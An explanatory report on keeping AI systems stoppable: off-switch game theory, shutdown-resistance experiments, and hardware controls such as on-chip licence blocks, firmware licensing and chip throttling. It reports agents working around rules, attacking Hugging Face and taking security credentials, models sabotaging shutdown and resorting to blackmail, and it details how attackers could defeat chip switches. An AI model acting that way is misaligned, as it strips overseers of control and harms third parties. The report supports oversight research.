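There is a strong case for pausing research models automatically and then having a person check them. Automatic pauses are harder to justify for customer-facing services, because a false alarm could interrupt a hospital or a bank, and an attacker who learned what set off the alarm could trigger it on purpose. For these services, it would be more sensible to let software suspend a single account or agent automatically, but require a person's approval before stopping the whole model.

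### What other companies promise

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The July agents, by contrast, worked around the rules when they could not solve a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

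The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive wants a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour. He argues that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. This is a sensible minimum, but OpenAI's staff had the right to stop a model throughout June and July, and that right is useful only to someone who knows that something is wrong.

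Anthropic has instead reduced the damage a test can do by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, Claude sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, who complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Cutting off internet access would have prevented this, but a 30-minute rule would not have helped because nobody noticed the action for weeks.

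Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI mistakenly thought it had isolated its agents. It also makes some tests less realistic, and a company eventually has to find out how a model behaves online. Outsiders know little about how often these measures fail. Rep. Greg Casar complains in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that Anthropic did not say how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised environment.

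### Why a model might accept being stopped

Microsoft's rule raises an older theoretical question about when a system that is good at pursuing a goal would let someone switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

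Suppose the grocery wholesaler's agent is considering a large order. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the order is worth +10 to the wholesaler and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

- If the agent places the order, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it shuts down, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a manager who always judges correctly, the manager approves the good order and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

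The agent does best by deferring to the manager, even without a rule requiring obedience. The manager knows something the agent doesn't, and the off switch lets the agent benefit from that knowledge.

Real managers make mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the order is good, and let *e* be the probability that the manager makes the wrong decision, which is the same for good and bad orders. Deferring is then worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10(*p* − *e*). Placing the order without asking is worth 20*p* − 10. Deferring is therefore better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the manager has to be wrong less often than the agent expects to be.

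| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Act | Defer, manager never wrong | Defer, manager wrong 10% of the time | Defer, manager wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

At 60% confidence, the agent should defer even to a manager who is wrong 30% of the time, but at 95% it should ignore one who is wrong only 10% of the time. If the agent is completely certain, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect manager. If waiting for the manager reduced the payoff by 5, deferring at 60% confidence would be worth only 1 even with a perfect manager, so the agent would do better to go ahead.

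These results are reassuring only if the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an order is good, but orders of this kind are good only 60% of the time, and the manager is wrong 10% of the time. The agent acts because it expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring. On average, it gets 2, when deferring would have got 5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) makes this point more generally, showing that mistakes in how programmers specify a system's goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

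People may also make mistakes because they see too little. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a human and an AI system see different things, a system that shares the human's goals may still do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. This is relevant to OpenAI's responders, who have half an hour to understand what an agent may have been doing for days.

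The assumption that the agent wants what the human wants is even more doubtful. If an agent mainly wants to pass a test, a human who would stop it from cheating is an obstacle. By METR's account, the July agents were more like this than like the agent in the game. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

One agent paused before running unauthorised code. Another agent then sent it a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A model trained to defer must therefore also learn whom to defer to and be able to check who sent an instruction.

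### How often models resist

Experiments on current models give mixed results. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it, and another OpenAI model did so in 12. Models from Anthropic and Google did not interfere when given the same instruction. In the larger study that Perez cites, Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance depended heavily on how clearly the model was instructed to allow shutdown.

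Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models resisted shutdown mostly because their instructions conflicted. The experimenters had told them to complete some tasks, but also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance they had been studying disappeared. This is good evidence against the idea that o3 was simply trying to preserve itself. The result is less reassuring about safety, because an operator in an emergency may not have worded every earlier instruction perfectly. Some models in the larger study also kept resisting after they were explicitly told not to interfere.

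Models can also resist by putting pressure on people. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Low rates in an obvious test may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would do elsewhere. The high rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour either, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other options.

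The 16% rate that Perez reports from more realistic situations is probably a better guide, although newer models may behave differently. Whatever the models' motives, a company should not depend on their consent. Control Room works without their consent, but it is software, and in July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security software within three hours of the alert. Hardware controls that the models can't access would be harder to tamper with.

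## An off-switch built into the chip

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) contains the most detailed design for a hardware control of this kind. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block would halt a small but essential operation unless an authoriser, such as a regulator, kept renewing its permission. Nobody has yet made a chip with these blocks.

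### The path of one licence

Each block stores a number called its usage allowance, which follows four rules:

- It starts at zero every time the chip powers on.
- It goes up by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence.
- It goes down by one each time the block performs an operation.
- When it reaches zero, the block halts the circuit it guards.

The guarded circuit can be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of the data's address is 0 and right if it is 1. If that switch halts, data stops arriving where the chip needs it, and the whole calculation fails.

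Suppose a company turns on a new chip, and each licence is worth a billion operations. For any one block, the process would go like this:

1. The block generates a random number 128 binary digits long, known as a challenge or nonce.
2. A small processor on the chip collects the challenges from all the blocks, and the company's computers forward them to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser decides whether the company may keep using the chip. If so, it signs the challenge with its private key, which produces the licence.
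4. The company's computers return the licence to the chip, which passes it to the right block.
5. The block checks the licence against its own challenge and the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the circuitry. If everything matches, the allowance rises from zero to a billion.
6. A billion operations later, the block halts its circuit unless another licence has arrived.

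Nobody has to trust the company or the network in between, because the block rejects altered licences and old ones.

An AI system that had taken over the company's servers couldn't produce licences either, but it could keep forwarding challenges and would keep getting licences until somebody alerted the authoriser. Security blocks would therefore not have stopped OpenAI's agents in June, when the staff on call saw no reason to stop the test.

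The licence also applies to the chip regardless of which model it is running. To stop one model, the authoriser would have to find out which chips were running it, and withholding their licences would stop any other work on them too. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates job-by-job approval as moderately feasible and two to five years away, but warns that the inspector might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms.

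Blocks do different amounts of work, so some might run out of allowance before others. A chip with only some blocks working could produce wrong results before it stopped completely, which might be worse for a hospital than the chip stopping all at once. It would be safer to make the whole chip stop as soon as the first block ran out.

### Why thousands of blocks

Petrie uses a dead man's switch because no "off" signal can reliably reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

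The large number of blocks is meant to reverse the usual disadvantage of defenders, who have to protect every weak point while an attacker needs to find only one. Suppose an attacker has a method that disables a block 99.9% of the time without damaging the circuit beside it. The method nearly always works on a chip with a single block, but a chip with 10,000 blocks will still have about ten locked on average, and the attacker will unlock every block on only about 1 such chip in 22,000.

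This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If all the blocks share a design flaw, an attacker could use it to disable every one of them. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. Petrie writes in one place that it would be all of them and in another that it would be the majority. The number depends on whether a calculation can avoid the parts of the chip that are still locked. This is a real possibility, because manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections turned off. Petrie proposes checking the chip's layout to make sure that every data path passes through several blocks.

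The blocks would take up very little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so the blocks would increase its transistor count by about 0.5%.

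Ansari considers the budget of 40,000 transistors per block tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. The arithmetic supports this, because the signature circuit leaves only about 4,000 transistors for the random-number generator, the counter, the guarded circuit and any protection. But even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would add only 1.5% to the chip's transistor count. The harder problem is probably fitting thousands of blocks into the chip's layout without slowing it down or introducing faults that lock out legitimate users.

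### Whether an old licence could fit a new challenge

If a block ever generated the same challenge twice, its owner could reuse the old licence. Petrie estimates the risk in a footnote that assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use. The footnote gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but these inputs give a tenth of that:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 trillion

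The printed figure would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses to calculate how much space the blocks need.

The mistake makes no practical difference. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new challenge matches any of 3.65 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁶. With ten times as many licences, it is about 1 in 10²⁵. Even an attacker who could generate a million new challenges every second for a year would have about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of matching any of the 3.65 trillion.

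This depends on the challenges being truly random, which is difficult to verify. Petrie therefore also describes a block that uses no random numbers. It combines its own identity number with a count of the licences it has used, and records each licence by permanently changing one bit of memory. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 bits, so 2,000 would be enough.

### What the length of a licence costs

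When an authoriser stops renewing a company's licences, the company's chips stop as their current licences expire. Suppose a regulator cuts off a company with 10,000 chips on daily licences, which expire at times spread evenly through the day. About 2,500 chips stop within six hours and half within twelve, but the last one runs for a full day. Some models might stop much sooner because they need many chips working together. If a copy of a model runs on 32 of these chips, the first of them will stop after about 44 minutes on average. To carry on, the company could regroup the chips whose licences were still valid.

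OpenAI's Control Room takes 35 seconds. A switch that takes a day is a poor first response to a model that is breaking into hospital networks, but it could be a useful backstop if the chips' owner refused to cooperate or nobody knew where the chips were. The delay would also give honest owners time to save their work and move essential services elsewhere, though a dishonest owner could use it to copy the model's weights to other machines.

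Shorter licences would reduce the delay but leave less time to repair a network fault. Petrie prioritises repairs and recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore contact, if necessary by satellite or by carrying the messages on a storage device.

A power cut would cause trouble however long the licences lasted, because every allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. If a storm cut off a data centre's electricity and network connection, restoring only the electricity would not get the chips working again.

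These times also assume that the chips run at full speed, because the blocks count operations, not hours. A day's allowance would last ten days on a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed. Petrie's rules add each new licence to whatever is left and don't set a maximum. An owner who ran a chip at a tenth of its normal speed for 30 days, and collected a full licence every day, could save up enough allowance for 27 days at full speed. A limit on the total allowance would prevent this.

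Frequent renewals would also require many signatures, since each block needs its own. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, two licences a day would mean about 231,000 signatures every second, and hourly licences would mean 2.8 million, far too many for officials to check individually. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which uses similar licences in a scheme for governing AI agents, separates slow decisions by people from fast metering on the chip, which doesn't need to contact anyone. In Petrie's design, people would similarly have to decide which owners qualified and leave the signing to machines. Those machines would need constant access to the private key, which would make the key harder to protect.

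Some data centres deliberately have no outside connection, and their owners may worry that the challenges could be used to smuggle out data. Petrie estimates that the challenges total about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes each, 1,000 challenges would total 16 kilobytes and 10,000 would total 160 kilobytes, so more blocks would increase this worry.

### A version for chips already in use

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier worked out a simpler version, called offline licensing, that might run on existing chips. It would put the check in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions.

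Each licence would be a small signed file containing the identity of one chip, the number of clock cycles it may run for, and a serial number unique to the licence. The firmware would check the signature and the chip's identity, and accept the licence only if its serial number was higher than any already used. It would then record that serial number and count down the cycles. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly six days on a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second.

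Petrie estimated that a team could develop a basic version in three months and a more robust one in six, and that chips could have it within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years. The chip would need three fairly common features:

- a check that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature;
- a barrier against reinstalling older firmware;
- protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

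NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, although they don't show how much of the protected memory is free, which could greatly affect how quickly a regulator can stop a chip. Petrie suggests recording used licences in memory that the chip can change only once, and thinks there may be tens or hundreds of spare bits. If there were 100, and each licence used one, a licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. A regulator might then have to wait 18 days for a chip to stop. Alternatively, the chip could request new permission whenever it starts, which would avoid the memory limit but complicate the system.

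Offline licensing's greatest weakness is that one piece of firmware does all the checking, so an attacker who gets past it unlocks the chip. If the manufacturer released a faulty version, owners who avoided later updates could exploit the fault indefinitely. With security blocks, a successful attack on one block would leave thousands of others in place.

The firmware version has two practical advantages besides speed. First, an owner could store several licences on the chip in advance, so a network fault would be less likely to interrupt its work. However, the owner could also use those licences to keep running the chip after a regulator had ordered a halt, so Petrie suggests making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they receive more. Second, if someone stole a regulator's private key, the manufacturer could issue firmware with a new public key, which it could not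 do for security blocks that had the old key fixed in their circuitry.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large AI projects even after the chips had been sold, but warns that well-funded groups might tamper with the firmware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has the more modest aim of using such measures alongside ordinary export controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. This seems realistic, because a smuggler who has to attack every chip may find the business unprofitable. A government that wants to pause all AI development, however, has to worry about the few groups that can afford the attack.

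Petrie's year has long passed. Chipmakers would have to cooperate with either version, but NVIDIA's David Reber says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches". His objection is as much political as technical.

### Who could defeat the switch

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats a hostile government as a harder case. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker and argues that the switch can be useful even if attackers can break it.

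| Attacker | Realistic kinds of attack | What the defence needs to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised work, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A well-funded private group in a permissive country | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A government with specialist laboratories | Detailed alteration of individual chips, or a weakness hidden during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

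Having thousands of blocks helps most against physical attacks, because the attacker has to repeat the work on every block of every chip. Ansari doubts that even a government could afford to do this to thousands of chips. The more serious danger is that a government might secretly introduce a weakness before the chips leave the factory, which would affect every chip at once. Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips to look for such changes.

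Existing security standards may not be enough either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that FIPS 140-3, an established standard for protecting cryptographic equipment, was not explicitly designed with hostile governments in mind.

An attacker could also ignore the blocks and steal the authoriser's private key. *Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds this key as the real governing authority, since the holder can license any chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft, and requiring several independent parties to approve the use of a key.

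Losing the key could be just as serious. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could issue new licences, and all the chips that depended on the key would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which makes this loss less likely but gives thieves more targets.

### What engineers could build now

Ansari's 2026 survey covers 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and sorts them into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because they have simpler and more ambitious versions.

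| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Engineers have work to do, but no fundamental research | Software that estimates a chip's location, a register of chips, licence checks built on existing security features |
| Requires R&D | The idea is plausible, but there is no working prototype | Off-switches in the chip, meters that count a chip's calculations |
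| Speculative | Only a concept exists | Cryptographic control of training by several parties |

Offline licensing fits best in the near-term group, since it relies on security features that some chips already have. Petrie's security blocks still need R&D. Engineers have separately developed compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured the complete design or tested it against physical attacks. The 0.5% figure is therefore an estimate based on published components.

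For metering, a related but different task, Ansari prefers other designs to Petrie's. In the near term, regulators could adapt the performance counters already on chips, which would be cheap but easy to tamper with. For international agreements, Ansari favours a single guard processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, because designers can concentrate protection in one place, though this would again create a single point of failure. Thousands of blocks seem better suited to stopping a chip, although a guard processor may be better at proving what the chip has done.

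The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which let buyers of some server processors pay to turn on extra features (HotHardware, *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*). Ansari calls the product commercially viable, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel is discontinuing it. Intel's licences controlled optional features, whereas Petrie's would control whether the chip worked at all.

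Other working systems solve different problems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the company Mithril have published an open-source demonstration of controlled AI use, and the institute says many such controls can run on existing hardware. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes NVIDIA's security product Sentry as able to quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Sentry does not make the chip depend on a licence.

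### How long new chips take to replace old ones

Even a finished design would protect only chips made after it was ready. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. If work had started when the survey came out in April 2026, the controls would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. *AI Security Priorities* also gives 18 months to 4 years for developing protection against attacks by governments, though the two figures may have a common source.

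Ansari worries that this may be too late. Governments can realistically demand changes to AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and Ansari thinks this leverage could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic estimate or 2036 on an optimistic one.

Four years for deployment may be too pessimistic, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that older generations of NVIDIA chips tend to fall below half of total NVIDIA computing power about four years after they first appear, but that period includes the time the older chips took to spread. A new generation can take over much faster. NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100, went from 3% of the total in early 2023 to 59% in the second quarter of 2024 and 77% by the end of that year.

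The world's stock of AI computing power is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was new by the end of the year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the latest yearly growth in capacity at 2.6 times. If that rate continued and every new chip had security blocks, chips without them would provide about 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. In practice, the changeover would be slower because manufacturers would not all add the blocks at the same time.

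These percentages understate the problem. The older chips would shrink as a share of the total mainly because there were so many new ones, and most of the older chips would still work. They would have enough computing power to run the models people use today, and no authoriser could stop them by withholding a licence.

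## Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In either of Petrie's designs, the chip stops working when its licence expires. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani at Princeton University proposed a milder approach in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They describe small circuits that would let someone slow an AI chip in steps, down to about a fifth of its normal speed, while a model is running on it. They have tested this slowdown only in simulation.

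### The case for a partial stop

People who see an AI agent behaving strangely often can't tell whether it is dangerous. Ma and Forzani argue that most existing controls force them to make a yes-or-no decision anyway. An agent either has permission to open a file or doesn't, and a chip is either on or off. Ma and Forzani think a full shutdown is best kept for threats that are certain and severe, because it also interrupts any other work on the chip. For less clear threats, they want a response that can get stronger as suspicion grows.

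Slowing the chip could help in two ways. If the agent keeps using the same model, each step takes longer, which gives people more time to investigate. If its operator switches to a smaller model to keep up the pace, the agent should be less capable of doing harm, though the smaller model may still be capable enough to do it. In the June dispute over Fable 5, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities.

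OpenAI's July incident shows how slower chips could give staff more time to respond. Working credentials for Hugging Face reached the agents' message board 26 minutes after one agent got a server to reveal its settings. At a fifth of the speed, this might have taken up to 130 minutes. Staff could have spent half an hour checking an alert and still had up to 100 minutes to act. The actual time would have been shorter, because agents spend some of their time waiting for websites and other programs, which a slower chip does not affect.

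But a partial stop isn't automatically a good compromise. Suppose an alert goes off about a model that hospitals use, and there is a 10% chance that the alert is real. If it is real, the model does $1 million of damage an hour at full speed. If it is false, each hour without the model costs the hospitals $100,000. Suppose also that the damage and the disruption both change in proportion to the model's speed. The expected costs per hour are then:

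- at full speed, 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000;
- with the model stopped, 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000;
- at one-fifth speed, 0.1 × $200,000 + 0.9 × $80,000 = $92,000.

Slowing the model is worse than stopping it, and no other speed would be better than stopping. When both losses are proportional to speed, the expected loss changes linearly with speed, so it is always lowest at either a full stop or full speed.

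A partial stop is the best choice only if at least one of the costs doesn't change in proportion to the chip's speed. For example, the hospitals might deal with urgent cases first, so that running at one-fifth speed costs them only $40,000 an hour. The expected cost then falls to $56,000, well below the cost of stopping. The damage might also fall by more than four-fifths if the slower speed let security staff keep up with the model. But a throttled agent that is one step away from publishing a password can still publish it. Throttling therefore seems best suited to harm that builds up over many steps, and a full stop to cases in which a single action could be disastrous.

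### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handles each request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. In the second, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The two phases strain different parts of the chip. During prefill, the chip does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches. During decode, it fetches a lot of data for each new token but does little arithmetic with it, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

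Much of this traffic passes through the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's processing cores share. The cache keeps copies of recently used data so the cores don't have to fetch it from the larger but slower main memory. Shrinking the cache should therefore mainly slow prefill, which reuses a lot of data. Decode should mainly slow down when the cache takes longer to respond, because the cores have little else to do while they wait.

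Ma and Forzani tested this on a simulated NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip than the H100. They simulated the large matrix multiplications that take up most of a model's running time, with sizes taken from three open-weight models. They tried ten ways of restricting the chip. Each one either cut a resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level or raised a delay to eight times normal.

The results closely matched the theory. Cutting the cache's capacity to an eighth lowered prefill speed by 80%, so prefill took five times as long, but lowered decode speed by only 3%. Raising the cache's delay eightfold did the reverse, lowering decode speed by 80% and prefill speed by 3%.

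Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network to an eighth of its normal speed reduced prefill speed even more, by 87%. It also reduced decode speed by 59% and would probably affect most other work on the chip. Ma and Forzani therefore treat changing clock speeds as a cruder option to keep in reserve.

They also combined the main calculations in each of the three models and found similar overall trends. During decode, however, attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier text, was much less sensitive to the cache delay. Attention took up little of the total time in their tests, which covered texts of up to 4,096 tokens. But the work it requires grows in proportion to the length of the text, and an agent that has been running for hours may have a far longer history. The delay might slow such an agent by much less than 80%.

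### Four throttles and what they cost

From the ten candidates, Ma and Forzani chose four that strongly affect AI and would be fairly easy to build. The table gives the loss of speed at the deepest cut. A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one binary digit.

| Throttle | How it works | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost | Flip-flops added | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | Bars new data from part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 57 microseconds |
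| Slower cache | Holds each request for a set time before the cache handles it | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure |
| Fewer replies | Lets the cache send data only at fixed intervals | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 4–5 microseconds |
| Fewer local ports | Limits how many sections of a core's own memory the core can use at once | 63% | 17% | None | About 4 microseconds |

The designs adapt mechanisms that engineers already understand. Intel, for instance, has long sold processors that can reserve parts of a cache for important programs. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, introduced the idea of restricting each core's own memory. Because this throttle works separately on each core, an operator could slow some cores and not others.

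All four throttles together would need 26,200 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors each, that is fewer than 800,000, compared with 400 million transistors for the 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's design. The count leaves out some other logic and the circuit that would check who had sent the command, but the throttles would still take up very little of the chip.

The chip can change from one level to another in a single clock cycle, although the full effect takes longer to appear. The effect of shrinking the cache takes longest, about 80,000 cycles, because the data already in the closed-off part stays usable until the model moves on to other data. The A100 runs at 1,410 million cycles a second, so this takes about 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani mistakenly convert it to about 50 milliseconds, which makes the delay in their design look nearly 900 times longer than it is.

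Another slip affects their analysis of using two throttles together. If two throttles each halve the chip's speed and act independently, the chip should run at a quarter of its normal speed. To show whether a pair does better or worse than this, Ma and Forzani calculate a score:

log(*P*ₐᵦ × *P*₀ ÷ (*P*ₐ × *P*ᵦ))

Here *P*₀ is normal performance, *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are performance with each throttle alone, and *P*ₐᵦ is performance with both. The paper treats a positive score as a sign that the throttles reinforce each other. Suppose each throttle alone halves the speed and both together reduce it to a tenth. If *P* means speed, as the paper defines it, the score is log(0.1 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5)) = log 0.4, which is negative. If *P* means running time, the score is log(10 × 1 ÷ (2 × 2)) = log 2.5, which is positive. The paper's interpretation of a positive score is therefore correct only if *P* means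 running time.

An engineer who used the formula as printed would choose the wrong pairs of throttles, but the conclusions are probably still right, because the physical explanation makes sense. Most pairs overlap, since a second throttle adds little once the first has created a bottleneck. But combining a smaller cache with slower main memory slows prefill especially badly, because the chip has to fetch more data from main memory and fetching it takes longer.

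### Other work on the same chip

Ma and Forzani ran six ordinary programs on the simulated chip, including graphics and scientific ones, and found that the throttles generally slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI calculations. The main exception was a physics program that relies heavily on the same local memory as one of the throttles. Turning off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

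This is an advantage over a switch that stops the whole chip. But six programs at their default settings are a small sample. The throttles can also only distinguish between kinds of calculation, and a dangerous model does much the same arithmetic as a hospital's harmless one, so if the two share a chip, both will slow down.

### What happens to a request, and what more chips can do

Suppose an agent's request normally takes 10 seconds, 1 for prefill and 9 for decode. If an operator slows the cache so that decode runs at a fifth of its normal speed, the request takes 1 + 9 × 5 = 46 seconds. If the operator shrinks the cache instead, prefill takes 5 seconds and decode a little over 9, for a total of about 14. Shrinking the cache would be the wrong throttle here because the agent would keep most of its speed.

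The best throttle can also change while the chip is running. Chips usually process many requests together in a batch. In a test of one common calculation, the cache delay worked best on small batches, while the other three throttles worked better on large ones. The crossover came at a batch size between 512 and 1,024. A company could therefore try to avoid the delay by using larger batches. Ma and Forzani consider these effects predictable and suggest combining throttles, but someone would then have to know what the chip was doing and adjust them.

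They also argue that clever programming could not recover much of the lost speed, because the software they tested already adapts well to the available resources. This is plausible, but they didn't report trying to write faster software for the throttled chips. An AI system that is good at programming might find speedups they missed.

A much simpler way to recover the lost output is to use more chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips generating text, and an authority slows them all to a fifth of their normal speed. With 5,000 chips slowed by the same amount, the company could produce as much text per hour as before. It would need only 800 more chips if those ran at full speed, because the original 1,000 would still produce as much as 200 full-speed chips.

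Each request in the example would still take 46 seconds, so throttling could slow a single agent that had to finish each step before starting the next. It would be less effective against agents working in parallel, like the roughly 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. To slow such a group, the authority would also have to limit how many chips the group's operator could use.

### Who detects the threat and sends the command

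Ma and Forzani leave detection open as a separate research problem but sketch two possibilities. The chip could work out whether a model was misbehaving, which would keep the whole process away from software the model might alter. But this would require much better methods for understanding what happens inside a model. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a command from outside, though the AI system or its operator might try to block it.

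Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, developed a circuit that takes commands from an external trusted monitor. The monitor sends a 64-byte message, and the circuit checks it using a secret key stored on the chip and a counter that prevents anyone from reusing an old message. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about a microsecond at the A100's speed. Anyone who extracted the key from the chip could forge commands, a weakness that digital signatures avoid.

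Forzani also tried disguising the command as ordinary sentences, presumably so that nobody would recognise and block it, but statistical analysis could still pick out the sentences.

An attacker could block the command to slow down, as with any stop signal, but combining the throttle with a licence could solve this. A chip whose licence had expired could drop to a fifth of its speed instead of stopping. An attacker would then gain nothing by blocking messages, and a hospital that lost its connection in a storm would still have service, though a slow one.

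The electronics would respond within microseconds, but having more options could slow the people making the decision. They would have to decide not only whether to act, as with an ordinary off-switch, but also which throttle to use and how far to turn it. A 10% suspicion does not correspond to any particular speed. The people on duty would need to agree on rules beforehand, including when to return the chip to full speed.

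### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already sold chips with a throttle, but to limit cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then rewarded people for repeating a particular calculation an enormous number of times, and gamers struggled to buy the same cards. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), an NVIDIA announcement, said that the new RTX 3060 card would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect the mining calculation and slow it down. NVIDIA also introduced separate products for professional miners.

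The limit lasted less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February. On 16 March, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that NVIDIA itself had released a driver without the complete throttle. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of the protection as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software. The driver carried NVIDIA's genuine signature, so the cards accepted it despite the handshake. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which did not expire.

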